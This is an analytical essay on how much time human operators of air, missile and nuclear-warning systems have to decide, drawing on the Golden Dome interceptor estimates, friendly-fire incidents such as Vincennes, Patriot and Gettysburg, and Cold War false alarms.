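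The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that an intercontinental missile would take about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. The warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 of those minutes, and existing American interceptors would try to hit it there. The main obstacle in this phase is telling the warhead from decoys, not a lack of time. Without air resistance, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and decades of work have not produced a reliable way to distinguish them. The final fall through the atmosphere takes less than a minute.

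### Boost-phase intercept and Golden Dome

A defence could avoid decoys by hitting the missile in its boost phase, while its rocket motors are still burning. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned national missile shield, is meant to include satellites that can do this. In August 2026 the competition to build them passed the first of four tests, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The Pentagon has not yet decided whether to buy them.

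Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, works through the timeline for a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes:

- at 30 seconds, satellites can reliably detect the launch;
- at 45 seconds, the defence has tracked the missile for long enough to aim an interceptor;
- at 75 seconds, the interceptor fires, if the defence allows 30 seconds to decide;
- at 175 seconds, the last chance of a useful hit passes.

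The interceptor therefore has 100 seconds to reach the missile, or 130 if it fires as soon as it can. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, proposed a constellation in which an interceptor might have to travel 955 km. Even if it accelerated at 15 times the force of gravity for the full 100 seconds, it would cover only about 735 km. Spreading the satellites out evenly reduces the distance to 510 km, but waiting 30 seconds before firing raises the mass of each satellite from 855 kg to 2,490 kg. Booz Allen had advertised satellites of 40 to 80 kg.

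The American Physical Society estimates that defending against a single North Korean Hwasong-18, which uses solid fuel, would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit if they fired almost automatically and 3,600 if the defence allowed 30 seconds to decide. Against the slower-burning Hwasong-15, the numbers are 400 and 500. The area an interceptor can cover is roughly proportional to the square of its flight time, so losing 30 seconds reduces coverage by a larger fraction when the flight time is already short.

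Software that replaced people in this short window would still have to work out whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another type of missile or a spoof, and where it is going. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for any extra time spent on these checks. Wright points out that the missile travels less than 10 km in altitude and range between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has gone about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which shows whether it uses solid or liquid fuel. An interceptor fired too early also needs more fuel to correct its course later. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would allow very early shots, but Wright doubts that such shots would be effective even if they were possible.

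Better sensors could weaken this objection. The American Physical Society accepts that better sensors and machine learning together might bring improvements that nobody has yet quantified. For now, removing the operator would save only the part of the 30 seconds that the operator spends thinking once the evidence is available.

Estimates of how many space-based interceptors are needed depend heavily on their assumptions. Lamb (2026), in the talk *The "Golden Dome"*, puts the requirement at 4,000 for one solid-fuel missile with 30 seconds to decide. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 7,800 for ten missiles at once, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reported in May 2026. The American Physical Society's figure for ten Hwasong-18s is 16,000, even with no time to decide. Lamb chaired the society's study, so his estimate and the society's are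 not independent. In all three estimates, however, allowing more seconds to decide would require many more interceptors.

### The budgets side by side

The table uses 10 seconds as the minimum time for an informed human decision. The figures marked "calculated" come from the formulas and examples above and do not account for complications such as air resistance.

| Case | Time available | Basis | Can a person judge each threat? |
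|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a missile's radar | Microseconds per pulse | Calculated | No |
| Filtering a busy network link | About a microsecond per packet | Calculated | No |
| Vehicle active protection | 0.4 s from 100 m; reaction within milliseconds | Calculated; Military & Aerospace Electronics | No |
| Last-ditch ship gun | 2–5 s within gun range | Calculated from the range in Smith | Only before it comes into range |
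| Ship's interceptor against a sea-skimmer | 21–70 s, including machine time | Calculated | Yes if slow, barely if fast |
| Mortar shells and short-range rockets | 29–45 s of flight | Calculated | Sometimes, if detection is quick |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 3–7 min from launch | Postol | Usually |
| Medium-range ballistic missile | 9–10 min from launch at 1,500 km | Calculated | Yes |
| Hypersonic glider | 3–7 min from the radar horizon | Calculated | Usually |
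| Boost-phase intercept | 30 s to decide, at a high cost | Wright; American Physical Society | Yes, on little evidence |
| Intercontinental missile in space | 20–30 min | American Physical Society | Yes |

An operator has less time to decide than the threat's flight time, because detection and the interceptor's own flight use up part of it. A mortar shell may be halfway to its target before the radar has calculated where it will land. Even so, the time is too short for any human involvement mostly when the defence acts within a few kilometres of what it protects, or acts on signals rather than physical objects.

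### When many missiles arrive together

An operator who needs 15 seconds to judge a missile can easily deal with one that allows 70 seconds for the decision. If eight arrive together, the operator has time to judge only four, so the problem becomes the number of decisions required in 70 seconds rather than the time each one takes.

The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If one appears every 20 seconds, the operator can keep up indefinitely. If one appears every 10 seconds, the operator falls 5 seconds further behind each time, and the thirteenth decision comes too late. A second operator would solve this, as long as the ship had enough interceptors and could guide enough of them at once. The operator could also approve firing at all eight objects with one decision, which would save time but be dangerous if one of them were an airliner.

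The same effect greatly increases the number of interceptors needed in orbit. As satellites move out of range, others replace them, and the American Physical Society estimates that this restores a constellation's coverage in about 200 seconds. If an enemy launched its missiles at least 200 seconds apart, the defence could treat them as a series of single attacks. Ten missiles launched together would require ten times as many interceptors, because all the interceptors that fire must be in range at the same moment.

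### Detecting the threat earlier

Raising the ship's radar from 20 metres to 30 extends its horizon by about 4 km, which gives only 5 more seconds against the faster sea-skimming missile. Putting a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres extends the horizon to about 235 km. The 21 seconds for everything else then become nearly four and a half minutes, with the same interceptor and crew. That is an upper limit, which assumes that the aircraft is in the air, its radar is pointed the right way and can pick out a small object against the waves, and the data link to the ship works.

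Satellites do something similar for ballistic missiles, whose exhaust is bright enough to detect from space soon after launch. They can't do much more for boost-phase intercept, because its timeline already relies on them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, promised a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that it would "expand decision space" (Guetlein (2026), *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*). That may prove true for a president, who could wait before responding if the defence worked, but the people operating the boost-phase satellites would have about half a minute to decide.

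### What pre-authorisation leaves to people

When people don't have time to judge each threat, they can still set the conditions for firing. A ship's crew might let its guns fire only at objects that approach fast and low, and switch them off while a helicopter lands. People also decide what to do after the shot. Trophy gives a tank's crew the type of weapon fired at them and the location it came from, according to Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2019). The crew can then take longer to decide whether to shoot back at a place where there may be civilians.

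Such rules work well for many of the fastest threats because those threats are physically distinctive. Few friendly or civilian objects fly towards a ship at 850 metres per second, 5 metres above the sea. The rules are less reliable at longer ranges, where a radar may be tracking anything from a missile to an airliner.

Dan Wald, Booz Allen's director of AI, has proposed moving the person controlling missile-defence fire from in the loop to on the loop. Defense One (2025) quotes him as saying that this would require fewer people, which is an argument about staffing rather than speed. Guetlein told a missile-defence symposium in August 2026 that Golden Dome's operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and would want more of it as a fight sped up.

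An operator who selected full automation during a crisis would be pre-authorising, perhaps days ahead, a shot at any rocket that met the criteria. This is hard to do safely in boost-phase intercept. Lamb warns that the short time for decisions raises the risk of firing by mistake. If the satellites fired at the earliest opportunity, 45 seconds after launch, a rocket carrying a satellite into orbit might also meet the criteria.

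## What happened when automated air defences were used

Militaries have used highly automated air defences in combat since the 1980s, so the claim that crews have no time can be checked against combat records. In the cases that investigators have described in most detail, the crews were usually working from wrong information, and some had minutes to think. If lack of time were the main problem, the worst mistakes should come from crews who had almost no time to think.

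### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a crew can track and attack many objects at once. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the engagement from the Pentagon's investigation and later accounts. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 a.m., and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. A prepared crew needs only about ten seconds to make an informed decision, a small fraction of those four minutes.

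The Pentagon's investigators still blamed "the compression of time" for leaving the captain of the Vincennes very little time to decide. They had a point, because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. Aegis's long-range radar should give crews more warning, but the Vincennes was so close to the airfield at Bandar Abbas that it lost much of this advantage.

Most of the mistakes, however, concerned the information that reached the captain. His crew told him that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, while Aegis showed it climbing. A change of track number probably contributed to this error. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American A-6 that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that really was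 descending. A more senior member of the team could have caught the error by checking the display, but did not. The crew also took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used for their warnings.

The frigate USS Sides, another American ship in the strait, did not have Aegis but received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The comparison is imperfect, since the airliner seemed to be heading for the Vincennes and the captain of the Sides had no gunboats to fight. More time might also have helped, because specialists on the Sides recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code almost as the Vincennes fired. Even so, the captain of the Sides judged the aircraft correctly in about as much time as the captain of the Vincennes took to decide.

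The captain of the Vincennes had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the Stark's crew had observed the jet for an hour, and its captain had decided not to attack it. American commanders then loosened the rules for opening fire. The two captains made opposite mistakes, and neither had to decide within seconds.

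The case gives some support to automation as a check on human error, rather than as a way to act faster. The computer had the right altitude but the crew misread it, so a program that compared the crew's report with the radar data might have saved the airliner. But Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so a fully automatic version would still have needed a person to identify the aircraft.

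### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have been used at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where a missile's track is easier to confuse with an aircraft's.

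During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired at nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent, or two of the 11 engagements.

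The loss of the F/A-18 is especially revealing because commanders had already tried to make room for human judgment. After the Tornado, they wanted a second look before any shot, so they had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley describes what followed:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track on the radar.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare.
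3. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. More time would have helped him only if he had used it to check the mode, or if the false track had disappeared. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

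Hawley doesn't give timings for either shot. Haste may have contributed more to the loss of the Tornado, because a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar cannot wait long.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, identified three main weaknesses. First, the identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Second, batteries often had little contact with the aircraft and ships that could have helped them identify what they were seeing. Third, the batteries operated largely automatically, with crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software.

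The board thought a heavy missile attack would require that much automation. The Army had prepared Patriot for such attacks, but the war mostly lacked them. Patriot faced nine missiles in 30 days, about one every three days, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The 18 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 11 shots. If the shots are treated as independent trials, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate also depends on how many enemy missiles there are. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up a large share of the shots because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have produced a friendly-fire rate of 1 percent. An automatic mode that is acceptable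 during a mass attack may therefore be reckless when there are few incoming missiles, even if the software is just as accurate.

### Crews as supervisors

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the warnings had not made it into crew training. Crews practised set drills, inexperienced soldiers filled key posts, and the prevailing culture encouraged crews to shoot early and trust the machine.

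Hawley argues more broadly that automation gives operators a job that people do badly. They have to watch a system that is nearly always right, notice the rare error, and take over quickly. Operators who no longer handle engagements also lose track of the wider situation and have to reconstruct it in an emergency. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require.

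Automation saves machine time but can still leave a crew with less time overall, because an operator who has been watching passively may take longer to understand an engagement than an active one. Suppose automation saves 5 seconds of machine time, but a passive operator needs 25 seconds to understand an engagement that an active operator would understand in 10. The crew is then 10 seconds worse off. By changing the operator's work, automation may cause some of the time shortage that seems to justify removing the operator.

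Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems. They argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's outputs. The crew of a last-ditch ship gun could meet those conditions only when deciding whether to switch it on. The cases Bode and Watts examine in detail are all disasters, so they show how supervision fails but not how often.

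The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. Hawley agrees that crews should decide whether to fire, but he is less confident that they can reliably supervise a fast, complicated system, even with better training. He also accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot or who interfered too much with the machine.

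The way a military restores human control can affect whether an air defence system remains useful. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a battery can get that permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. There were no more missiles to intercept after the order.

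The Army later added a better remedy called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a target, so the computer does the fast calculations and a nearby person decides whether to shoot, without asking a distant headquarters.

Training improved less. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that the latest version of Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

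### USS Carney

The best testimony from combat that crews sometimes have only seconds to respond comes from Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney. The ship spent much of its deployment from October 2023 to spring 2024 in the Red Sea, defending ships against missiles and drones that the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement, fired from Yemen. Robertson described having nine to 20 seconds in engagements with anti-ship ballistic missiles, the fastest weapons he faced.

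People still took part in those decisions. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* reports that sailors had to decide in that time whether and how to respond, and Robertson said they relied on "pre-planned responses". They had worked out much of their response before the missile appeared and mainly had to recognise which situation they were in. This is partial pre-authorisation, and it only works if the crew has rehearsed the right situations.

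Robertson was speaking to reporters from experience rather than from a log, and it isn't clear whether he was counting from when the missile was first detected or from when his crew recognised what it was. The difference could be large, since short-range ballistic missiles typically fly for minutes.

His figure is for ballistic missiles, which accounted for only some of the Carney's 51 engagements in six months. In one engagement in December, the ship shot down 14 drones. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 km, so the difficulty would mainly be the number of drones rather than the time available to react to each one.

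### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The Gettysburg had Aegis, like the Vincennes. The first interceptor destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

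The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times describe a long list of problems:

- The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty that night.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.
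- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own.
- Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.
- The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group.

The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch changed while the jets were returning, so the operators who saw two unknown contacts had only just taken over. They should still have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

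Nearly all of this happened hours or weeks before the engagement. The investigators concluded that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him recover it, and that his decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". They also thought people at several levels could have prevented the engagement.

The crew may well have felt they had almost no time. A real cruise missile would have left them perhaps a minute to respond, but they had no need to decide quickly about a jet returning to its carrier. Much of the time pressure therefore came from misidentifying the jet, as it did for the crews who misidentified aircraft in 1988 and 2003.

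The response after the first shot gives more support to the worry that people react too slowly. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the carrier group's lawyer noticed the markings of friendly aircraft on what the display had shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26, so most of that delay did not affect the two jets. But an order within a few seconds might have prevented the second launch, and the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet. The War Zone reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

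A human veto therefore failed when it had to work quickly. One remedy would be software that blocks shots at aircraft approaching a carrier to land, using machine speed to prevent firing. But the ship's existing software also contributed to the failure. Navy officials told The War Zone that problems connecting Aegis with IFF affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

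### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The Kuwaiti defence ministry first announced that several American planes had crashed, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). US Central Command then stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

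New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the loss of three US F-15Es to the 2003 shootdowns by Patriot, a ground-based missile system, but conceded that the cause might not come out soon. Two days after the incident, the Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with the initial reports, who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered the country's airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed this account but could not confirm it. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported much the same, and that Central Command had never specified whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

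No official finding on the cause appears to have come out since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets only as friendly-fire losses. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in September that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully public, and that experts who examined footage thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. The earlier version still appears in Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, which describes air defence operators tracking a cluttered radar picture and mistaking the F-15Es for Iranian threats.

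If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot who fired the missiles himself made the same kind of mistake three times in one engagement, so we can learn little about automated air defences from the incident. We do not know how long he had to decide or what information he had from his controllers and instruments. In another recent loss, on December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary finding in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). To judge automated defences fairly, we would need to compare their mistakes with those that people make without them, and nobody seems to have the figures to do that properly.

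### Successful interceptions

Defenders of automation can reply that these mistakes should be weighed against how often the systems work. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. One missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. In the Red Sea, according to Marine Corps Times, the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident. The Carney alone shot down missiles and drones for months.

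These results are a strong argument for keeping automation in air defence. Even Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks the details of intercepting a ballistic missile are too complex and too fast for people to handle directly. But the successes don't establish that the decision to fire must also be automatic. The Carney's crew made that decision themselves, at least some of the time, in 20 seconds or less. And the nine missiles in 2003 were far short of the mass attack that the board thought required a largely automatic Patriot.

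Militaries have also been wrong about how well their defences worked. Hawley notes that scientists disputed Patriot's record against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent about the automatic mode. Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) argues that the system is still used often despite years of failures. The count of interceptions from 2003 is more reliable because other sensors observed eight of them, but the targets were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had.

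The larger difficulty is that mistakes are documented in much more detail than successes. The Navy produced 152 pages on the Gettysburg, whereas the public learns about most successful interceptions from a sentence in a press release. Near misses may leave no public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of Patriot batteries coming close to shooting down friendly aircraft, and operators must sometimes have noticed a false track and stopped the shot. Without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate how often human supervision works. The Defense Science Board's full report is also classified, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg.

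Because of these gaps, the cases are better evidence of how crews make mistakes than of how often. Hawley similarly says that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of mistakes an automated weapon will lead its crew to make, but not how many or when.

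## Nuclear warning and the time left to decide

The captain of a destroyer may have ten or twenty seconds to judge an incoming missile. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have minutes, but would have to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody can call back. Even half an hour can be too short for that decision.

### Where the half hour goes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how the United States would detect one. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later. Officers want both because they rely on different physical effects, so a single cause is unlikely to produce a false reading in both.

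According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the older radars alone gave about 15. An early radar system gave three to seven minutes of warning for a missile fired by a submarine just off the coast.

A president who wants to fire the missiles in American silos before the attack destroys them must also leave time for the missiles to get away. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, which the National Security Archive (2019) cites, estimated that this takes about seven minutes after the president decides.

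| | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile fired near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 25–30 min | 3–7 min |
| From the decision until US missiles are clear | about 7 min | about 7 min |
| Left for checking, briefing and deciding | 18–23 min | none |

The submarine column is a worst case, because warheads would take longer to reach silos far inland. But Hart and Goldwater point out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the command posts and radars first.

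Officers would need part of the 18 to 23 minutes to check the warning, find the president and explain the options. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that this would leave the president at most 10 minutes. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives a similar figure and allows less than a minute for the briefing.

### A deadline that comes from policy

These limits apply only to a state that wants to fire before the first warhead lands, a policy called launch on warning. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, the state can still retaliate hours or days later, so the president can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

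For decades, the United States has had the option to delay its response to a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that a president could wait because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might survive. But during that delay, the attack could destroy missiles in their silos and damage the communications needed to order a response.

American officials disagreed about whether avoiding those losses was worth the risk. The National Security Archive's documents include these positions:

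- Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, thought in 1970 that the prospect of a quick launch would make attacking the silos unattractive.
- Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.
- William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in 1979 that the sensors weren't good enough, and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".
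- A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but objected to a policy that required it.

The Reagan administration decided not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but wanted Soviet planners to be unsure what the United States would do. As a candidate, George W. Bush criticised the high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for quick launch, but neither changed the posture.

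Soviet planners also considered riding out an attack and retaliating afterwards, partly because their early warning systems were too poor to support a faster response. Blair argued that launch on warning became central once those systems improved. Most of the Soviet documents that might settle the matter are still secret.

### The American false alarms

The case for waiting is strongest if warnings are often wrong. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and sensor changes, and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders, and never reached the next stage, which brings in the president. If software had judged the 147 possible threats without human review and been right 99 percent of the time,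 it would probably have reported one or two attacks that weren't happening.

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reports that officers elsewhere noticed within 60 seconds that the picture made no sense, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They formally dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force chronology, says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that the alarm was false. By then, at least ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

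In a well-known story, Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from calling Carter when Odom phones again to say that other systems show nothing. The story comes second-hand from Robert Gates, who served on Carter's staff. The time seems wrong for November 9, because Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The details fit June 3, 1980, at least as well, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the displays went from 200 missiles to 2,020.

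The cause in June was a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the sequence at the different command posts:

1. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, saw two submarine missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes it had ordered bomber crews to start their engines.
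2. Six minutes after the first false reading, its display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
3. Twelve minutes after the first reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.
4. After 32 minutes, officers closed the threat assessment conference.

A real missile from Russia would have arrived before the conference ended. But Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attack data differed between posts. Formally closing the incident took much longer. NORAD reproduced the fault on June 6 while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

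Strategic Air Command could risk reacting that quickly because a crew can switch its engines off, whereas a missile launch cannot be reversed. Even a reversible precaution can look to the other side like preparation for an attack. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, an official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

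Some false alarms began with real missiles. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise off the Kuril Islands included a missile launch. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In October 1979, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes this October alarm, which left Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

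### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles and that he had been told to expect a massive strike.

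Petrov's reasoning is a good example of what Boyd meant by orientation. He interpreted the light the satellite measured using his idea of how a war would begin. But the same reasoning might have misled him if the clouds had produced hundreds of false launch warnings, or if a real attack had begun with a few missiles.

It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Horowitz writes that war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Chatham House describes a less direct danger. A warning from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command for a launch order that someone would still have had to give.

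On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket resembling an American Trident submarine missile rise off Norway. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Its launch team had sent a notification, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that the warning crew did not know about the notification. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connects Russia's leader to his commanders. Forden thinks the briefcase's display must have shown no wider attack, because Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields. The rocket fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

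A former CIA official called Russia's 1995 false alarm over a Norwegian research rocket the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions that description, noting that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake.

In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people could check the alarm against other sensors. Software could make that comparison too, and a fairly simple program might have stopped the June 1980 alarms. People were harder to replace in judging how far to trust a new satellite or whether an attack made political sense. The political scientist Scott Sagan warns that people might have made worse judgments in a crisis, when an attack would have seemed more plausible.

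### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. Their engineers built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation even then. In the National Security Archive's account, the system checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country.

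Accounts disagree about how much the officers in Perimeter's bunker decided. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a version in which the system checks for a response from the General Staff and, if none comes, transfers launch authority to local commanders and fires the rockets. Analysts also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. If a launch required the bunker crew to act, the system was semi-automatic, although a crew cut off from everyone else would have had little basis for overruling it.

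Perimeter mainly addressed the risk that commanders would be killed or cut off, rather than the risk that they would decide too slowly. It could have reduced the pressure to hurry, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The danger is that the system could wrongly register them as dead.

### Why a state might automate

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends above all on whether it believes they would survive a first strike. A state that is confident they would survive gains little from responding faster and has a lot to lose from an accident. He therefore expects North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate than the United States, and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern.

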